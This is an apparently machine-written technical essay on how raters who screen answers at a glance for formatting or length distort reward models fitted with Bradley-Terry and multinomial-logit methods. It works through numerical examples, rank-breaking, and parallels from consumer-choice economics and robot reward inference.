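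Screening changes how a reward model weighs both formatting and quality. Suppose the model scores each answer as w times its quality, plus a bonus b if the answer is formatted. This generously assumes that the model measures quality perfectly. Suppose also that raters screen half the time, every pair has one formatted and one plain answer, and Δ is −2, 0 or 2 equally often. Without screening, the fit would give w = 1 and b = 0. With screening, it gives w = 0.57 and b = 1.31.

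Under those weights, formatting makes up for about 2.3 units of quality. The reward model therefore gives a formatted answer the same score as a plain one that raters would prefer nine times in ten if they read both. In a full comparison, these raters would not give up any quality for formatting.

Suppose the developer now adds an equal number of pairs whose formatting matches, with the same three quality gaps. Raters judge these on quality alone, so the weight on quality rises to 0.80. But the formatting bonus also rises, to 1.50, because a model that weights quality more heavily needs a larger bonus to explain why formatted answers keep winning despite their low quality. Formatting still makes up for about 1.9 units of quality. The added pairs therefore reduce the distortion in this example but don't come close to removing it.

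### A floor under bad answers

As the passing answer gets worse, σ(Δ) approaches 0 and the win rate approaches λ. So when λ = 0.5, an answer that passes the screen wins at least half of its votes against a failing answer, no matter how bad the passing answer is.

No fixed bonus can reproduce this floor. At Δ = −5, the formatted answer wins 50.3% of the time, but a model with a bonus of 1.10, which is correct for equally good answers, predicts 2%. Raising the bonus to 5.01 corrects that prediction, but the model then predicts that a formatted answer beats an equally good plain one 99% of the time instead of the correct 75%.

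The model with the smaller bonus underestimates how often raters will pick the terrible answer, yet scores that answer 1.10 higher than its quality warrants. If a developer raises the bonus to correct the prediction, the model will predict votes on such pairs more accurately, but its scores will move further from what raters value. Accuracy in predicting votes is therefore a poor guide to whether the reward is right, at least when the votes used to check it come from raters who screen in the same way.

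### Three answers that no scores can fit

With a single pair, some score gap always reproduces the win rate. With three answers to the same prompt, the required gaps can conflict. Suppose answer a is formatted and has quality 0, b is plain and has quality 0, and c is plain and has quality 2. Raters again screen half the time.

- Against b, answer a passes and b fails, and they are equally good. Answer a wins 75% of the votes, which is a log-odds of 1.10.
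- Between c and b, neither passes, so raters compare them on quality. Answer c wins 88% of the votes, a log-odds of 2.
- Against c, answer a passes but is worse by 2. It still wins 56% of the votes, a log-odds of 0.24.

If scores could reproduce all of this, a would be 1.10 above b and c would be 2 above b, so a would have to be 0.90 below c. The votes put it 0.24 above. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) writes the same requirement in terms of win rates. If p_ab is the probability that a beats b, and p_bc that b beats c, then the Bradley-Terry model requires

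p_ac = p_ab·p_bc / (1 + 2·p_ab·p_bc − p_ab − p_bc).

With p_ab = 0.75 and p_bc = 0.12, this predicts that a beats c 29% of the time, but a actually wins 56%. The baseball paper measures such gaps on the log-odds scale, where this one is 1.14.

Adding the log-odds around the loop, from a to b to c and back to a, gives 1.10 − 2 − 0.24 = −1.14, the same number with a minus sign. This sum equals the cue bonus for a against b (1.10) minus the cue bonus for a against c (2.24). The sum equals the difference between the two bonuses in any loop of one formatted and two plain answers, so the misfit comes from the variation in the bonus. If b and c were equally good, the two bonuses would be equal and the log-odds would sum to zero.

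The raters' majorities form a consistent ranking, since a beats c, c beats b, and a beats b, but no single set of scores can reproduce the strengths of all three majorities. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains this limitation by counting. There are n(n − 1)/2 win rates among n answers but only n − 1 free scores to fit them, because one score can be set to zero, so three answers have three win rates and two free scores.

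Replacing the logistic function with another increasing curve wouldn't help. Bradley-Terry probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if a usually beats c, and c usually beats b, then a's win rate against b must be at least as high as the larger of those two win rates. Any model that turns a score gap into a win rate through an increasing curve has the same property, because the gap between a and b is at least as large as each of the other two. Here a would have to beat b at least 88% of the time, but it wins only 75%. A larger neural network would have the same limitation as long as it gave each answer a single score.

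What a Bradley-Terry fit does with these three answers depends on which pairs raters compare. The table sets the score of b to zero.

| Pairs that raters compare | Score of a | Score of c | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a–b and b–c | 1.10 | 2.00 | c |
| a–b and a–c | 1.10 | 0.86 | a |
| a–c and b–c | 2.24 | 2.00 | a |
| All three, equally often | 1.48 | 1.49 | c, barely |
| *Actual quality* | *0* | *2* | *c* |

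A model fitted to only two of the three pairs fits them perfectly, but which answer scores highest depends on which pair is missing. A model fitted to all three gives a and c nearly the same score, although c is better by 2.

The close result in the fourth row follows from a theorem by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They study hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or various kinds of irrationality. Whether the rater screened also fits this definition. They prove that when raters compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. Here the average win rate is 66.1% for c and 65.5% for a.

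An answer's average win rate depends on which answers it is compared with. Suppose the developer adds a fourth answer, d, an excellent plain answer with quality 4. Answer a wins 51% of its votes against d because of the floor, while c wins only 12%. The averages are now 61% for a and 48% for c. Adding d therefore makes the fit rank the mediocre formatted answer, a, above the good plain one, c, although neither answer nor any rater's opinion of them has changed.

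### Xing's criterion, projection and reversal

The loop calculation is an instance of a general rule. Xing states the rule in a single-author preprint from July 2026, which models limited attention rather than screening. When a chain of comparisons connects any two answers in a set, some set of scores reproduces all the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons.

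Scores that match the log-odds exist exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. If scores exist, the log-odds around a loop such as a, b, c sum to (r_a − r_b) + (r_b − r_c) + (r_c − r_a), which is zero because each score appears once with each sign. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, we can set one answer's score to zero and find each other answer's score by adding up the log-odds along a path from it to the first answer. All such paths give the same total, so the scores are consistent.

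Pukdee and colleagues cite work on conditions of this kind going back to Good in 1955. Xing's contribution is to apply the rule to raters whose attention varies. The rule depends only on the log-odds, whatever produced them, so it applies equally to screened votes.

Xing's next result describes the fit when some loop does not sum to zero. If all the log-odds are small, the Bradley-Terry scores are approximately those that minimise

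Σ ρ_ij (ℓ_ij − (r_i − r_j))²,

where ℓ_ij is the observed log-odds of i beating j, and ρ_ij is the share of comparisons that involve this pair. In geometric terms, the fit projects the observed log-odds onto the nearest set that scores can produce and discards the rest. Jiang, Lim and colleagues introduced this way of splitting comparison data into a part that scores explain and a part that runs in circles, in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008).

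For answers a, b and c, compared equally often, the projection spreads the discrepancy of 1.14 evenly, adjusting each log-odds by 0.38. With b at zero, a scores 1.48 and c scores 1.62, whereas the actual Bradley-Terry fit gives 1.48 and 1.49. The results differ because the logistic curve flattens at high win rates, and a log-odds of 2 is large enough for this to matter. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) notes that, in general, the fit to win-or-lose data finds the closest match in probabilities, not log-odds. Comparing every pair equally often therefore does not guarantee that the fit recovers the part of the log-odds that scores could explain.

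Xing also gives an example in which the projection reverses a ranking even though every majority is right. Answers A, B and C have true values 2, 1 and 0. Raters pay close attention to B against C, less to A against B, and very little to A against C. The log-odds for the better answer are 5ε for B over C and ε for each of the other two pairs, where ε is a small number. With equal numbers of comparisons and C at zero, the approximate fit solves two equations,

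2r_A − r_B = 2ε and 2r_B − r_A = 4ε,

which give r_A = 8ε/3 and r_B = 10ε/3. The fit ranks B above A, although A is the better answer and wins most of its votes against both of the others. B gets its lead from beating C by a wide margin in the one comparison that raters examined closely. Xing reports that the reversal also holds at ε = 0.4, where the win rates are about 60%, 60% and 88%, so it does not depend on votes being nearly even.

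Screening can also cause this kind of reversal, even at a modest rate. Suppose raters screen 20% of the time and compare pairs drawn from three answers, a formatted one of quality 0 and two plain ones of quality 1 and 5. The quality-5 answer beats the quality-1 answer 98% of the time and the formatted answer 79% of the time, and the quality-1 answer beats the formatted answer 58% of the time. The better answer therefore wins most comparisons in every pair. But the formatted answer's average win rate is 31% and the quality-1 answer's is 30%, so a single-utility model fit to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks the formatted answer above the quality-1 answer.

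The margin is only about 0.03 on the score scale, while the true gap is 1 in the other direction. It comes from the floor. One rater in five never gets as far as comparing the formatted answer with the best one, so the formatted answer loses to the best one less heavily than the middle answer does. A developer who checked each pair's majority vote against a careful expert's judgment would find no errors, but would still get the wrong ranking.

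### When the scores fit perfectly

Misfit would at least warn a developer that one score per answer can't explain the votes. But screening often leaves no misfit at all.

This happens when the quality gap is the same in every pair of one formatted and one plain answer. If all the answers to a prompt are equally good and raters screen half the time, formatted answers beat plain ones 75% of the time, and pairs with matching formatting split evenly. A score of 1.10 for formatted answers and 0 for plain ones fits these rates exactly, and the rates would be the same if raters valued formatting at 1.10.

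The fit can also be nearly perfect when the gaps vary but formatted answers are always much better than plain ones. At λ = 0.5, the bonus is 0.76 at Δ = 2 and 0.70 at Δ = 4, so a single value works well for both. That dataset would look clean, but the bonus fitted to it would be too small to explain the votes once the developer started comparing bad formatted answers with good plain ones.

Low screening rates are hard to notice for a different reason. In the three-answer example, if raters screen 10% of the time, answer a beats c 21% of the time, but the other two win rates imply 14%. With a hundred votes on each pair, chance alone could easily produce that difference.

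A cue can escape detection as misfit at any quality gap if it shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount instead of deciding the vote. Suppose good formatting always adds 1.10 to the log-odds, and the rater then weighs quality as usual. Xing shows that in this case, mentioned earlier, the scores absorb the default exactly. The log-odds become 1.10 for a over b, 2 for c over b and −0.90 for a over c, and they sum to zero around the loop. If the shift comes only from a visual habit and not a preference, the scores contain the same error as before, but the fit doesn't reveal it.

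The most common reason for a perfect fit is probably that the data contain no loops, since raters usually compare an answer with only one other. Xing's condition then holds automatically, whatever the raters did. The reward model still has to use the same features across many prompts, so some inconsistency may appear there, as in the example where a single formatting bonus had to cover three different quality gaps. But a developer could see it only with a measure of quality that did not come from the screened votes.

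## Cutoffs on graded cues and choices among several answers

So far, each answer has either had the cue or lacked it, and raters have mostly compared two answers. This section covers cues that come in degrees, such as length, and rating tasks that show four or more answers, as some do. Both affect what a single-utility model learns from screening.

### A minimum length learned as a taste for length

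Suppose raters rule out answers under 100 words half the time and are otherwise indifferent to length. They compare four equally good answers of 50, 150, 250 and 350 words, and the developer collects the same number of votes on each of the six pairs. By the two-answer formula, each longer answer beats the 50-word one 75% of the time, a log-odds of 1.10. Votes on the other three pairs split evenly.

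A simple reward model might add a fixed amount β for every 100 words. Let d be the difference in length in hundreds of words, and ℓ the log-odds in favour of the longer answer. The β with the smallest squared errors in the log-odds is

β = Σ dℓ / Σ d² = 1.10 × (1 + 2 + 3) / 20 ≈ 0.33.

Developers normally fit reward models by maximum likelihood instead. Three pairs differ by 100 words, two by 200 and one by 300, so the maximum-likelihood β solves

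3σ(β) + 4σ(2β) + 3σ(3β) = 6.5,

which gives β ≈ 0.31.

| Pair (words) | Longer answer wins | Fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 150 | 75% | 58% |
| 50 and 250 | 75% | 65% |
| 50 and 350 | 75% | 72% |
| 150 and 250 | 50% | 58% |
| 150 and 350 | 50% | 65% |
| 250 and 350 | 50% | 58% |

The model has turned a single step at 100 words into a steady slope. Its predictions are wrong by up to 17 percentage points within the data and by much more outside it. For example, it scores a 1,050-word answer about 2.2 above a 350-word one (2.3 with the least-squares slope) and predicts that the longer answer would win 90% of the votes, although these raters would split evenly.

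The slope also depends on which answer lengths the developer collects. If the dataset also had equally good answers of 450 and 550 words, β would fall to 0.15. If it had only 50-word and 150-word answers, β would be 1.10 and the model would fit the votes perfectly, but it would score the 1,050-word answer 7.7 higher than the 350-word one.

Raters probably don't all use the same cutoff. Suppose a third of them use 100 words, a third 200 and a third 300, and each still screens half the time. An answer then wins 58% of its votes when it is 100 words longer than its rival, 67% when it is 200 words longer, and 75% when it is 300 words longer. A slope of 0.35 predicts all three figures to within one percentage point. To the developer, this would look like a steady preference for longer answers, even though no rater prefers 1,050 words to 350.

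### What a flexible model does instead

A neural network can learn the step because it is not limited to a straight line. If it scores 50-word answers at 0 and the other three lengths at 1.10, it reproduces all six win rates. *A Multinomial Probit Model with Choquet Integral and Attribute Cut-offs* (2021) describes choice models that represent cutoffs in a similar way, by subtracting a penalty from an option's utility when the option violates a cutoff. A reward model with such a step still mistakes the effect of screening for value, but it no longer rewards every extra word.

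However, the votes put no constraint on the scores of lengths that nobody rated. Write L for the length in words and add any multiple of

(L − 50)(L − 150)(L − 250)(L − 350)

to the scores. The product is zero at all four lengths in the data, so the fit to the votes stays perfect. At 1,050 words the product is not zero, so the score there could be anything. What the network actually does at that length depends on its architecture, its training and the other features of the text.

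Even a small change in the form of the model affects the estimated reward gap. If the reward depends on the logarithm of length instead of linearly on length, the 1,050-word answer's lead over the 350-word one falls from 2.2 to 0.63 in the maximum-likelihood fit to the same votes.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how reward varies with length in real reward models. They trained reward models on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, then trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone. Below 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the reward rose almost in a straight line as length increased. Above that, it rose much more slowly and in some cases fell slightly. They point out that several earlier corrections for length bias had assumed a straight line at all lengths.

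This shape could come from a minimum length, if most raters' cutoffs were below 100 tokens, or from raters who want enough detail to answer the question and care little for more. Zhao and colleagues note that people often prefer more detailed answers, which tend to be longer. Their small network was trained only to correlate with the reward, so its curve shows the shape of the relationship but not its size in log-odds. The result is therefore consistent with screening but only weak evidence for it.

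### Maximum lengths and slopes with the wrong sign

Raters may also rule out answers that look too long. If the cutoff is a maximum of 300 words and nothing else changes, the slope is −0.31 per 100 words. The model then scores a 50-word answer 0.63 higher than a 250-word answer that the raters like equally.

The slope can have the opposite sign to the raters' real preference. Suppose each extra 100 words is worth 0.20 to raters who read both answers, because they value detail. The 350-word answer is then the best of the four, but raters who screen rule it out at a glance. At λ = 0.5, it wins only 27% of its votes against the 250-word answer, 30% against the 150-word answer and 32% against the 50-word answer. The maximum-likelihood slope is −0.17, so the model gives shorter answers higher rewards. With these lengths and this screening rate, the slope has the wrong sign unless each extra 100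 words is worth more than about 0.51 to raters who read both answers.

*Semiparametric Estimation of a CES Demand System* (2015) reports that ignoring how consumers select their consideration sets can give the estimated effect of price on demand the wrong sign. The demand curve then slopes upward, as if a higher price made people buy more. The statistical setting is different, but there too the researcher mistakes an effect of selection for a preference.

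The effects of a minimum and a maximum can also cancel out. The hotel customer in Akchen and Mitrofanov's example wanted a price between $150 and $200 a night. If raters similarly rule out answers under 100 words or over 300, and all four answers are equally good, the fitted slope for length is exactly zero. Screening affects four of the six pairs, but a developer who looked only for a straight-line effect of length would find no effect.

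### Picking the best of several answers

When a rater picks one answer out of K, the usual single-utility model is the multinomial logit. It gives answer i the probability

P(i) = e^(u_i) / Σ_j e^(u_j),

which is the Bradley-Terry formula when K = 2. The difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

Suppose that K answers are equally good and exactly one passes the screen. A rater who screens picks that answer, and a rater who doesn't screen picks each answer with probability 1/K. The passing answer therefore wins with probability λ + (1 − λ)/K, and each of the others with probability (1 − λ)/K. Dividing the first by the second and taking the logarithm gives

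cue bonus = log(1 + Kλ/(1 − λ)).

| Screening rate λ | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 1.39 |
| 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| 0.75 | 1.95 | 2.56 | 3.33 |

Within each row, the raters have the same values and screen equally often. The bonus grows because a glance that rules out eight rivals does more for the passing answer than a glance that rules out one. (This also makes menu size a possible test for screening.)

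More precisely, the bonus depends on how likely a passing answer would have been to win anyway. Let π be the probability that a rater who compared all the answers would pick one that passes. When raters screen, the passing answers share all the votes, so each one's chance of winning is 1/π times what it would be in a full comparison. Averaging over raters who screen and raters who don't, screening multiplies a passing answer's chance by 1 − λ + λ/π and a failing answer's chance by 1 − λ. The bonus is therefore

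log(1 + λ/((1 − λ)π)),

whatever the quality of the answers and however many of them pass. When one of K equally good answers passes, π = 1/K, which gives the formula above.

So showing raters more answers doesn't always increase the bonus. If half of the answers pass and all are equally good, the bonus at λ = 0.5 is 1.10 whether the rater sees two answers or eight. If raters see all four lengths from the earlier example at once and use the 100-word minimum, three of the four pass. The step is then 0.85, and a straight-line fit gives 0.20 per 100 words instead of 0.31.

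The bonus is largest when few answers pass and those few are bad. Suppose raters choose among one formatted answer and three plain ones, each of which is better than the formatted one by 2. Raters who fully compared all four would pick the formatted answer only 4% of the time, but with λ = 0.5 it gets 52% of the votes. The fitted bonus for formatting is 3.18, compared with 2.24 if raters had chosen between the formatted answer and only one of the plain ones.

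The table also holds λ fixed, but in the experiments on decision strategies, people relied more on elimination when they had more alternatives. If raters screened in 10% of pairs but in 50% of choices among four answers, the bonus for a single passing answer would rise from 0.20 to 1.61, mostly because of the higher screening rate.

Transport researchers have a related problem when they don't know which routes a traveller considered. Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, proves that a logit model can recover the traveller's values if the researcher includes only options the traveller has chosen at least once. The proof assumes a long history in which the options and choice probabilities stay the same, although simulations suggest that as few as five earlier choices may be enough. The method would be hard to apply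 to AI answers because a rater typically judges a given set of answers only once.

### One glance becomes several labels

Developers often split a choice or a ranking into pairs to train on it with the Bradley-Terry loss. Statisticians call this rank-breaking. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) gives the example of someone who picks *a* from *a*, *b* and *c*. The data become "*a* over *b*" and "*a* over *c*", and the fit treats the two comparisons as independent.

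The best-known case in language modelling is InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had raters rank between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 labels. The reward model's dataset had about 33,000 training prompts.

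If one of these raters had glanced at nine answers and kept only the formatted one, that one decision would have produced eight labels in favour of formatting. If four of the nine had passed, the screening would have produced 20 of the 36 labels. The paper does not indicate how often this happened, if at all.

The size of the bonus depends on what the developer asks raters for and how the developer fits the reward model to it. The next table assumes that λ = 0.5, all the answers are equally good and only one passes. Raters who screen while ranking put that answer first and rank the others on quality.

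| Rater's task | Fitting method | Bonus, K = 4 | Bonus, K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best | Multinomial logit, or split into pairs | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| Rank all | Split into pairs | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Rank all | Likelihood of the whole ranking | 1.00 | 0.89 |

When a developer splits a full ranking into pairs, every pair appears in the data, and the passing answer ranks above any given rival 75% of the time, however many answers there are. When a rater instead picks the best of four answers, a pair gets a label only if one of its two answers was picked. The rater picks the passing answer 62.5% of the time and any given rival 12.5% of the time, so five out of six labels between them favour the passing answer. This gives the passing answer a bonus of log 5, compared with log 3 from full rankings.

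The last row uses the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. If the passing answer is not ranked first, the rater was not screening. The later choices in that ranking then show no preference for formatting, which lowers the estimate.

Splitting is not always a mistake. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, explain that some ways of splitting partial rankings leave an error that no amount of data removes. But pairing the winner with every loser, at equal weight, recovers the right scores if the Plackett-Luce model is true. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that under the same model, splitting full rankings into pairs and fitting them whole both converge on the right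 scores, with less variance when they are fitted whole. Raters who screen don't follow the Plackett-Luce model, so these guarantees don't cover them, and the two fits to the same rankings converge on different bonuses.

Splitting a ranking into pairs also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the table's nine-answer ranking, the passing answer appears in eight pairs. Eight independent votes, each with a 75% chance of favoring that answer, would give a win rate with a variance of 0.023. But a rater who screens gives the passing answer all eight wins together, and the true variance is 0.115. The eight labels contain about as much information on the win rate as 1.6 independent votes. Even without screening, they would be worth only 2.4, because pairs from the same ranking overlap. A developer who treated the labels as eight independent votes would calculate a standard error less than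 half the correct size.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, which they attributed to the strong correlation between comparisons from the same ranking. When they instead processed all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged the loss over them, the model predicted held-out comparisons much better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that without this averaging, prompts with more answers would count more, since nine answers give six times as many pairs as four.

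Averaging keeps one ranking from counting as 36 separate pieces of evidence, but it doesn't change how the loss treats each pair. With one passing answer per prompt and λ = 0.5, the averaged loss still gives formatting a bonus of 1.10. Averaging also doesn't recover which labels came from the same glance. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on reward learning for robots, makes the general point that splitting a ranking keeps the data but loses its joint structure.

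### How recent datasets ask for preferences

Choices among several answers are still common. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) say that preference datasets typically show raters at most four answers. In their own dataset, Community Alignment, 3,603 people in five countries made 233,319 choices, picking the best of four answers each time. Some researchers then split these choices into pairs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, turns 3,144 of the English choices into 9,432 pairs, three per choice, but also reports a result for the original sets of four.

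Researchers still collect full rankings. In *Instructions are all you need* (2025), participants ranked five answers to each of 50 instructions by how well they met five explicit constraints, so each ranking implies ten pairwise comparisons. Checking constraints one by one may discourage participants from screening on layout, but it might also encourage them to discard an answer at the first constraint it breaks.

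Community Alignment has some protection against hasty choices. Zhang and colleagues paid raters by the hour, trained them, gave them attention tests and audited their written explanations, which accompany 44% of the choices. But the way they built the sets of answers could make one answer stand out. In the first turn of each conversation, a language model prompted for diverse values wrote three of the four answers, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer. If the default answer usually differs from the others in length or layout, a rater could pick it at a glance. With equally good answers, a rater who picked it this way half the time would give it a bonus of 1.61, compared with 1.10 if the rater saw it next to only one other answer.

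## How large the error is when the true choice process is known

To measure the error directly, a researcher has to know what a person values and which options that person considered. Nobody knows both for people who rate AI answers. In a simulation, the researcher sets both and can compare what a model learns with the values that produced the choices. Economists who study sales data don't know buyers' true values, so they can only compare a model in which buyers consider every product with one in which buyers consider only some.

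### A robot that assumes the wrong set of options

Freedman and colleagues start with a shopper who notices only the flashier of two packets of peanuts, which costs more and contains less. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

The robot learns by Bayes' rule. It starts with many possible reward functions and gives more weight to those that make the observed choice likely. It assumes that a person choosing from a set C follows a multinomial logit, so that option c has probability

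P(c | C) = e^(β·r(c)) / Σ e^(β·r(c′)),

where r is the reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. Because the sum runs over the options in C, a robot that assumes the wrong set draws a different conclusion from the same choice.

Freedman and colleagues sort the possible mistakes by two questions. Is the robot's assumed set too small, too large, or only partly the same as the person's? And did the person consider the best option in either set? (If the robot's set is too small, the person must have considered the best option, so there are five classes and not six.)

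They tested each class in four simulated worlds, each a grid of 20 by 20 squares, some of which contain lava. A robot starts in the upper-left corner and has 35 moves to reach a goal in the lower-right corner. The reward is a weighted sum of the lava the robot touches, whether it reaches the goal, and the number of steps it takes. The robot knows the goal has a weight of 2, but must infer the other two weights from a route that a simulated human demonstrates. The human always demonstrates the best route in their own set.

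For each class, the researchers drew six random pairs of sets in each world, which made 24 trials. The robot then planned a route using what it had inferred. Regret is the true reward the robot would have earned if it had known the human's set, minus the true reward it actually earned.

| Class | Robot's assumed set | Human considered the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | too small | yes | 0.04 |
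| A2 | too large | yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | partly the same | yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | too large | no | 0.228 |
| B3 | partly the same | no | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, because a wrong belief about the weights often left the robot's best route unchanged. The high mean in class B3 comes from a few trials with very high regret, the worst of which reached 24.7.

In those disasters, the robot inferred the opposite of the truth. In one example, the human could choose between only two routes, both poor, and demonstrated the one with slightly less lava. The robot didn't account for the rejected route and assumed the human could have shown several others, all shorter and with less lava. It therefore concluded that the human wanted long routes and lava.

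The researchers also tested a more realistic bias in a fifth world, where the human considered only routes that ended at the goal, since people may take "goal" to mean the place to stop. That excluded a route that avoided the lava, so the human demonstrated a long route through some lava. The robot assumed that the human had considered the lava-free route and rejected it. Its regret was 0.666, a third of what the goal was worth in the random trials. This experiment is their closest to screening, because a simple rule removed a good option and the robot treated its absence as a judgement of its quality.

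### When the mistakes cancel

The results for A1 and A2 are mirror images, as a theorem in the same paper implies. Suppose the human would pick the same option from either of two sets, X and Y. Let R(X) be the true reward the robot earns if it assumes the human chose from X, and R(Y) the true reward if it assumes Y. If the human chose from X and the robot assumes Y, the regret is R(X) − R(Y). If the sets are swapped, it is R(Y) − R(X). When both cases are equally likely, the gains and losses from the incorrect assumption cancel, and the average regret is zero.

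The theorem offers little reassurance about reward modelling, because a reward model always assumes that the rater considered both answers and so never makes the opposite mistake of assuming too small a set. The theorem also requires the person to make the same choice from either set, which fails whenever screening removes the answer that would have won.

Screened pairs therefore belong to A2 or B2, the two classes in which the assumed set is too large. If the rater discarded the worse answer (A2), assuming a full comparison can even help, because the label is correct and the model learns from it. In B2, the rater discarded the better answer, so the label favors the worse one.

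In the gridworlds, B2 was much less harmful than B3. Freedman and colleagues explain that if the human considered at least two routes, the robot's larger set must include one worse than the demonstrated route, so the robot can't treat the demonstrated route as the worst available. But a rater who has screened out one of two answers has only one left. If that is the worse answer, the reward model's assumed set contains nothing worse, and the model can conclude that it is the better one, as in B3.

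Suppose a model starts with a 50% chance that the correct loan answer, A, is better by 2 and a 50% chance that the formatted one, B, is better by 2. After one vote for B, the chance that B is better rises to 88% if the model treats the vote as a full comparison, but stays at 50% if the model accounts for the rater having read only B.

More votes make this worse. If A is really better and raters screen half the time, B wins about 56 of 100 votes. The model that assumes full comparisons multiplies its odds on B by e² for each vote for B and divides them by e² for each vote for A. Its final odds are e²⁴, or about 26 billion to one, in favour of the wrong answer. A model given the correct screening rate would assign almost all its probability to A being better, based on the same 100 votes. Real reward models allow for more than two possibilities, but they can become overconfident in the same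 way.

### How wrong a model of people can be

Screening is only one way people depart from a learner's model of them. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with several other kinds of irrationality, in randomly generated decision problems and in a driving task. In some runs the learner used the correct model of the person's irrationality, and in others it modeled everyone as a slightly noisy optimizer. Using the wrong model caused far more error than the irrationality itself.

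In one of the paper's examples, a short-sighted person in a gridworld looks at most four steps ahead and sees only the nearby reward. The learner assumes the person also saw a more distant reward, and infers that the distant reward can't be much larger than the nearby one. This is similar to screening in that the learner undervalues an option because the person never saw it.

The wrong assumptions in these examples are large, but even a nearly correct model of raters isn't guaranteed to give nearly correct scores. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small, deliberately constructed bias in behaviour can make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. They also identify assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model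 of the person. They check these results on control tasks with simulated and human data.

The screening formula behaves in both ways. When λ is small and the quality gap is moderate, the cue bonus is roughly

λ(1 + e^(−Δ)).

If raters screen in 1% of comparisons and the formatted answer is worse by 2, the bonus is about 0.08. Doubling the screening rate roughly doubles the bonus, so a small error in the model of the rater causes a small error in the reward. But if the formatted answer is worse by 8, the same 1% screening rate produces a bonus of 3.4. The formatted answer's win rate rises only from 0.03% to 1.03%, but its log-odds of winning rise from -8 to about -4.6.

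Rare screening is therefore dangerous mainly when the dataset contains very unequal pairs. A developer would need thousands of votes on such pairs to estimate these win rates accurately. A reward model that applies one bonus to all prompts would also average the extreme cases with many milder ones.

### Ten options considered out of a hundred

Guevara simulated 1,000 people who each choose from a menu of 100 alternatives but consider only 10 of them. The alternatives differ in two attractive features, a and b, and a price, p. The screening that selects the 10 gives a, b and p weights of 1, 1 and −1, while the true coefficients, which govern the final choice, are 0.5, 1 and −2. So a counts as much as b in the screening but only half as much in the final choice.

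Guevara fitted an ordinary logit model that assumed everyone had considered all 100 alternatives, and repeated the experiment 100 times. The true ratio of the coefficient on a to the coefficient on b was 0.5. The fitted ratio was 32% too high on average, or about 0.66, and it was above 0.5 in every repetition. When the model included only the 10 alternatives each person had considered, the average error was 0.77%, too small to distinguish from chance.

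Guevara reports the ratio because the size of a single logit coefficient depends partly on how noisy the choices are. The ratio is also what matters for a reward model, because it measures how much of one feature makes up for a lack of another.

A rough calculation explains the direction of the error. Suppose an alternative's chance of being considered were proportional to e^(a + b − p). Once considered, its chance of being chosen from a large set is roughly proportional to e^(0.5a + b − 2p). Multiplying the two gives e^(1.5a + 2b − 3p), so a model that ignored screening would estimate the ratio of a's weight to b's as 1.5/2 = 0.75 instead of 0.5. The simulated bias is smaller, probably because the most attractive alternatives were almost always considered, so screening did little to separate them.

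The fitted ratio therefore mixes the weights people use to screen with those they use to choose. Guevara found qualitatively the same result when the simulated people used elimination by aspects to form their sets, so the bias is not specific to one screening process. Its size varies with the menu, however. The simulated people never weighed 90% of their alternatives, whereas someone comparing two answers can discard at most half.

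### Computers and cola

Market studies show how much the assumption can change real estimates. By the 1990s, marketing researchers had connected limited choice sets with measures of price competition, for example in *Limited choice sets, local price response and implied measures of price competition* (Bronnenberg and Vanhonacker, 1996). The personal computer market is a natural place to look for such an effect because the 15 largest firms launched about 200 new models a year in the late 1990s, and buyers could hardly have known about all of them.

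Goeree (2008), *Limited Information and Advertising in the US Personal Computer Industry*, used data on 723 PC models sold between 1996 and 1998. Following Manski, the study sums over the consideration sets a buyer might have, and it lets advertising affect the chance that a buyer knows about each computer. It estimated a median markup of about 19% in 1998, while a traditional model, which assumes every buyer knows about every computer, gave 5%.

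The two markups differ because the models give different estimates of how readily buyers switch. For a firm with one product, the markup as a share of the price is 1 divided by the price elasticity, which is the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by 1%. A markup of 19% then corresponds to an elasticity of about 5, and a markup of 5% to an elasticity of 20. Computer makers sell many products, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, the traditional model makes buyers look much more sensitive to price than Goeree's model does, probably because the traditional model assumes they could have switched to computers they had never heard of.

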